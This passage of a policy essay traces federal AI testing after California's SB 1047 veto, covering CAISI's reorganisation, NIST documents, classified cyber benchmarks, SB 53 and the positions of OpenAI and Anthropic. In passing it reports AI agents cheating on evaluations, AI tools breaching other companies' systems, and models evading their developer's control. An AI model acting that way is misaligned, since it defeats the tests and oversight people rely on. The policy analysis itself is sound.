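The Associated Press reported in November that the Center had also stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun asking in August why it no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. In August, Ro Khanna asked Lutnick specifically why the Center had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The Center may have continued testing in private, which could still help the government and the companies, but state legislatures, auditors and courts can't use results they don't see.

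On 29 September 2026, two years to the day after the SB 1047 veto, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Department of Commerce. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump also announced a voluntary safety accord with leading companies that day. Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to the Associated Press. By November, the administration had not said how it would check whether they were keeping their promises.

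In October the administration was planning to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought the Center might gain influence and money. Both could happen, but either way the Center would be less like the independent technical body that SB 1047's opponents had recommended to California.

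Meanwhile the most important federal testing had moved to the intelligence agencies. In June 2026 Trump ordered them to develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold. Under the voluntary scheme, the government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they release them to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

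A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary AI safety tests were final but did not describe the metrics or how the government would report the results, Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Five weeks after the official's statement, the White House had still not released the testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

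These tests support OpenAI's 2024 claim that federal agencies could do work that no state could. California has no equivalent of the NSA, and there are good reasons to keep the details of a hacking test secret, since attackers could learn from them. But the critics of SB 1047 had asked California to wait for standards it could use, and a state can't write a secret threshold into its law. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch an error. She proposed that independent research centers with security clearance check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

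Public tests also began to appear. In July NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Withholding the data matters because a model that saw the questions in training can score well without having the ability being tested. In October Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the Center. It is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A developer worried about chemical weapons would have waited 25 months after the veto for a public test linked to the federal body.

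### What SB 1047's auditors and regulators could have used

SB 1047's links to federal work would have been tested on 1 January 2026, when annual audits were to begin, and on 1 January 2027, when the state's own audit rules and safety guidance were due.

Suppose a company had trained a covered model in 2025 and was preparing for its first audit in January 2026. Its staff could have consulted at least these federal documents:

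| Document | Status on 1 January 2026 | Use to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Final since January 2023 | How to assign responsibility for risks and record decisions |
| Generative AI profile (AI 600-1) | Final since July 2024 | Advice to test for weapons-related abilities, without the tests |
| Secure software practices for generative AI | Final since July 2024 | Ways to protect training data and model weights |
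| Misuse guidance (AI 800-1) | Second draft; comments closed in March 2025 | Detailed steps for judging misuse, with appendices on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft; comments open until 30 January 2026 | Early advice on securing AI systems and resisting attacks that use AI |

NIST finalized the guidance on secure software in July 2024, along with two other documents (Akin Gump, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources*, 2024). It still expected to revise the Cyber AI Profile after the comments came in.

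The company would have found the most useful advice on catastrophic misuse in a draft. SB 1047 did not mention drafts, but a careful company would have read this one anyway, since it described what federal experts thought sensible. If the company had an agreement with the Center, it might also have had federal test results to show its auditor. The bill named the AI Safety Institute, which had become the Center by then, but a court would probably have treated the two as the same body, and the bill also named NIST.

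The auditor would have had less guidance, because none of these documents explained how to audit a frontier developer. Some checks would still have been straightforward, such as whether the company had published its protocol, run the tests it described and secured its model weights as promised. It would have been harder to judge whether the company had taken reasonable care against a model acting with little human oversight, and AI 800-1 would have been little help because it dealt with people who deliberately misuse a model.

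By early December 2026, state officials would have been finishing the rules due on 1 January 2027. They could have added NIST AI 800-4, which gathers findings from workshops and published research, to the list. They could also have added the key evaluation practices that, according to NIST, an international network of government AI institutes had published, and looked at DualChem. They would still have had no final version of AI 800-1, and they could not have made their rules consistent with classified benchmarks they were not allowed to see.

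Lofgren and the trade associations had correctly predicted that California would have to write rules before the federal standards were finished. The state would have had a lot of freedom and little help. But waiting another two years would not have solved the problem. The SB 1047 timetable might even have encouraged NIST to finish the draft, since the document would then have had legal consequences in the state where many leading developers are based. The timetable could also have led the companies to lobby for weaker guidance.

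### Evaluation science in 2026

Two years after the veto, the science of testing was still unsettled. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* argued that frontier AI was exposing the limits of current testing systems. The Center's research blog, as listed by NIST, has a post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents. If an agent can pass a test by cheating, its score is a poor guide to its abilities. This supports Lofgren's doubts about whether testers could confidently confirm that a model was dangerous, and a court asked to stop a release under SB 1047 would still have faced disputed tests in 2026. But it also weakens the case for waiting, because two more years of research had not resolved the problems with testing, and the models had become far more capable.

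### OpenAI's narrower request and SB 53

Wiener drew on the expert group's report for a new bill, SB 53. While the legislature was considering it, OpenAI again asked California to defer to federal work, this time as part of a state law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, proposed in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) that the state treat a developer as complying with its rules if it had entered a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. He argued that these bodies could carry out reviews that a state "simply cannot do", including tests that needed sensitive information. OpenAI (2025) also warned of a patchwork of state rules, counting about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures that year.

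Lehane's proposal made less sense for CAISI than for the European code. The code contains commitments that Lehane described as similar to those California was considering. An agreement with CAISI lets federal staff test a model, but NIST had not announced any requirement that a company act on the results. Under the proposal, a developer could therefore have met California's safety law by agreeing to a test, whatever the test found. The state would also have been relying on a body that would lose two directors within a year.

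Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, the day SB 1047's audits would have begun. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and report on their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047. SB 53 imposes no duty of reasonable care toward the public and does not ban the release of dangerous models, and its maximum penalty is $1 million. Late amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

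SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches "incorporating national standards", international standards and industry best practices. Readers can therefore see whether the company uses NIST's guidance, but the company can choose how much of it to adopt. SB 1047 would have required a company to consider NIST's guidance but not to explain publicly how it had done so.

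The other provision came closer to what Lehane had asked for. California's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's own rules. A developer can then choose to meet the federal rule instead, and breaking that rule would violate state law. The office may designate even voluntary guidance, so a company that chose this route could be legally bound by a document that NIST had written as advice. Unlike Lehane's proposal, the provision gives a company credit for meeting a requirement, not for signing an agreement. Congress had passed no incident-reporting law for frontier developers by December 2026, so the office had little to designate.

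California imposed its own duties on developers without waiting for the federal work. Developers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anthropic had unsuccessfully requested the 15-day period for SB 1047. The law also covers models that evade their developer's control, which AI 800-1 leaves out. By 1 January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend to the legislature whether to change the definitions of the models and companies covered.

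CalChamber and TechNet said they would oppose SB 53 unless the legislature amended it, although the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes. In 2024, CalChamber had offered to support a law built on the Institute's voluntary guidance. SB 53 required companies to address national standards and prescribed none of its own, so it is not obvious what more the two groups could have gained from that kind of law.

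Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. It still thought that frontier safety was best handled federally, but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That phrase fits the early versions of SB 1047 much better than the final one, which let developers choose their own tests and which Anthropic had judged likely to do more good than harm. Anthropic also wanted later laws to require developers to give more detail about their tests, and to let regulators update the rules as the technology changed.

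OpenAI had moved further by July 2026. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised the frontier safety laws of California and New York and the Illinois legislation, and called the process "reverse federalism". Lehane still preferred a national law, but thought states could create a national standard in practice by passing matching laws. Lehane listed published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits as essential. SB 1047 contained all of them. In 2024, Jason Kwon had written for OpenAI that frontier safety should be left to the federal government.

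OpenAI continued to argue for relying on federal expertise. Lehane wrote that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, and he wanted the government to strengthen CAISI and put it at the center of testing. The final version of SB 1047 did not require the state to test models, but it would have let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a release, which could have drawn California into the kind of decision Lehane wanted to reserve for Washington. Federal officials have used such a power. In 2026, Anthropic announced that the government had issued an export control directive suspending all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive relied on trade law, and CAISI has no comparable power.

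Lofgren does not appear to have said publicly whether the Center's later troubles changed her view of SB 1047. Khanna signed the August 2024 letter in which the delegation asked Newsom for a veto and pointed to ongoing work in federal agencies as an alternative to state action. Almost exactly two years later, he wrote to Lutnick to ask why one of those agencies had no permanent leader.
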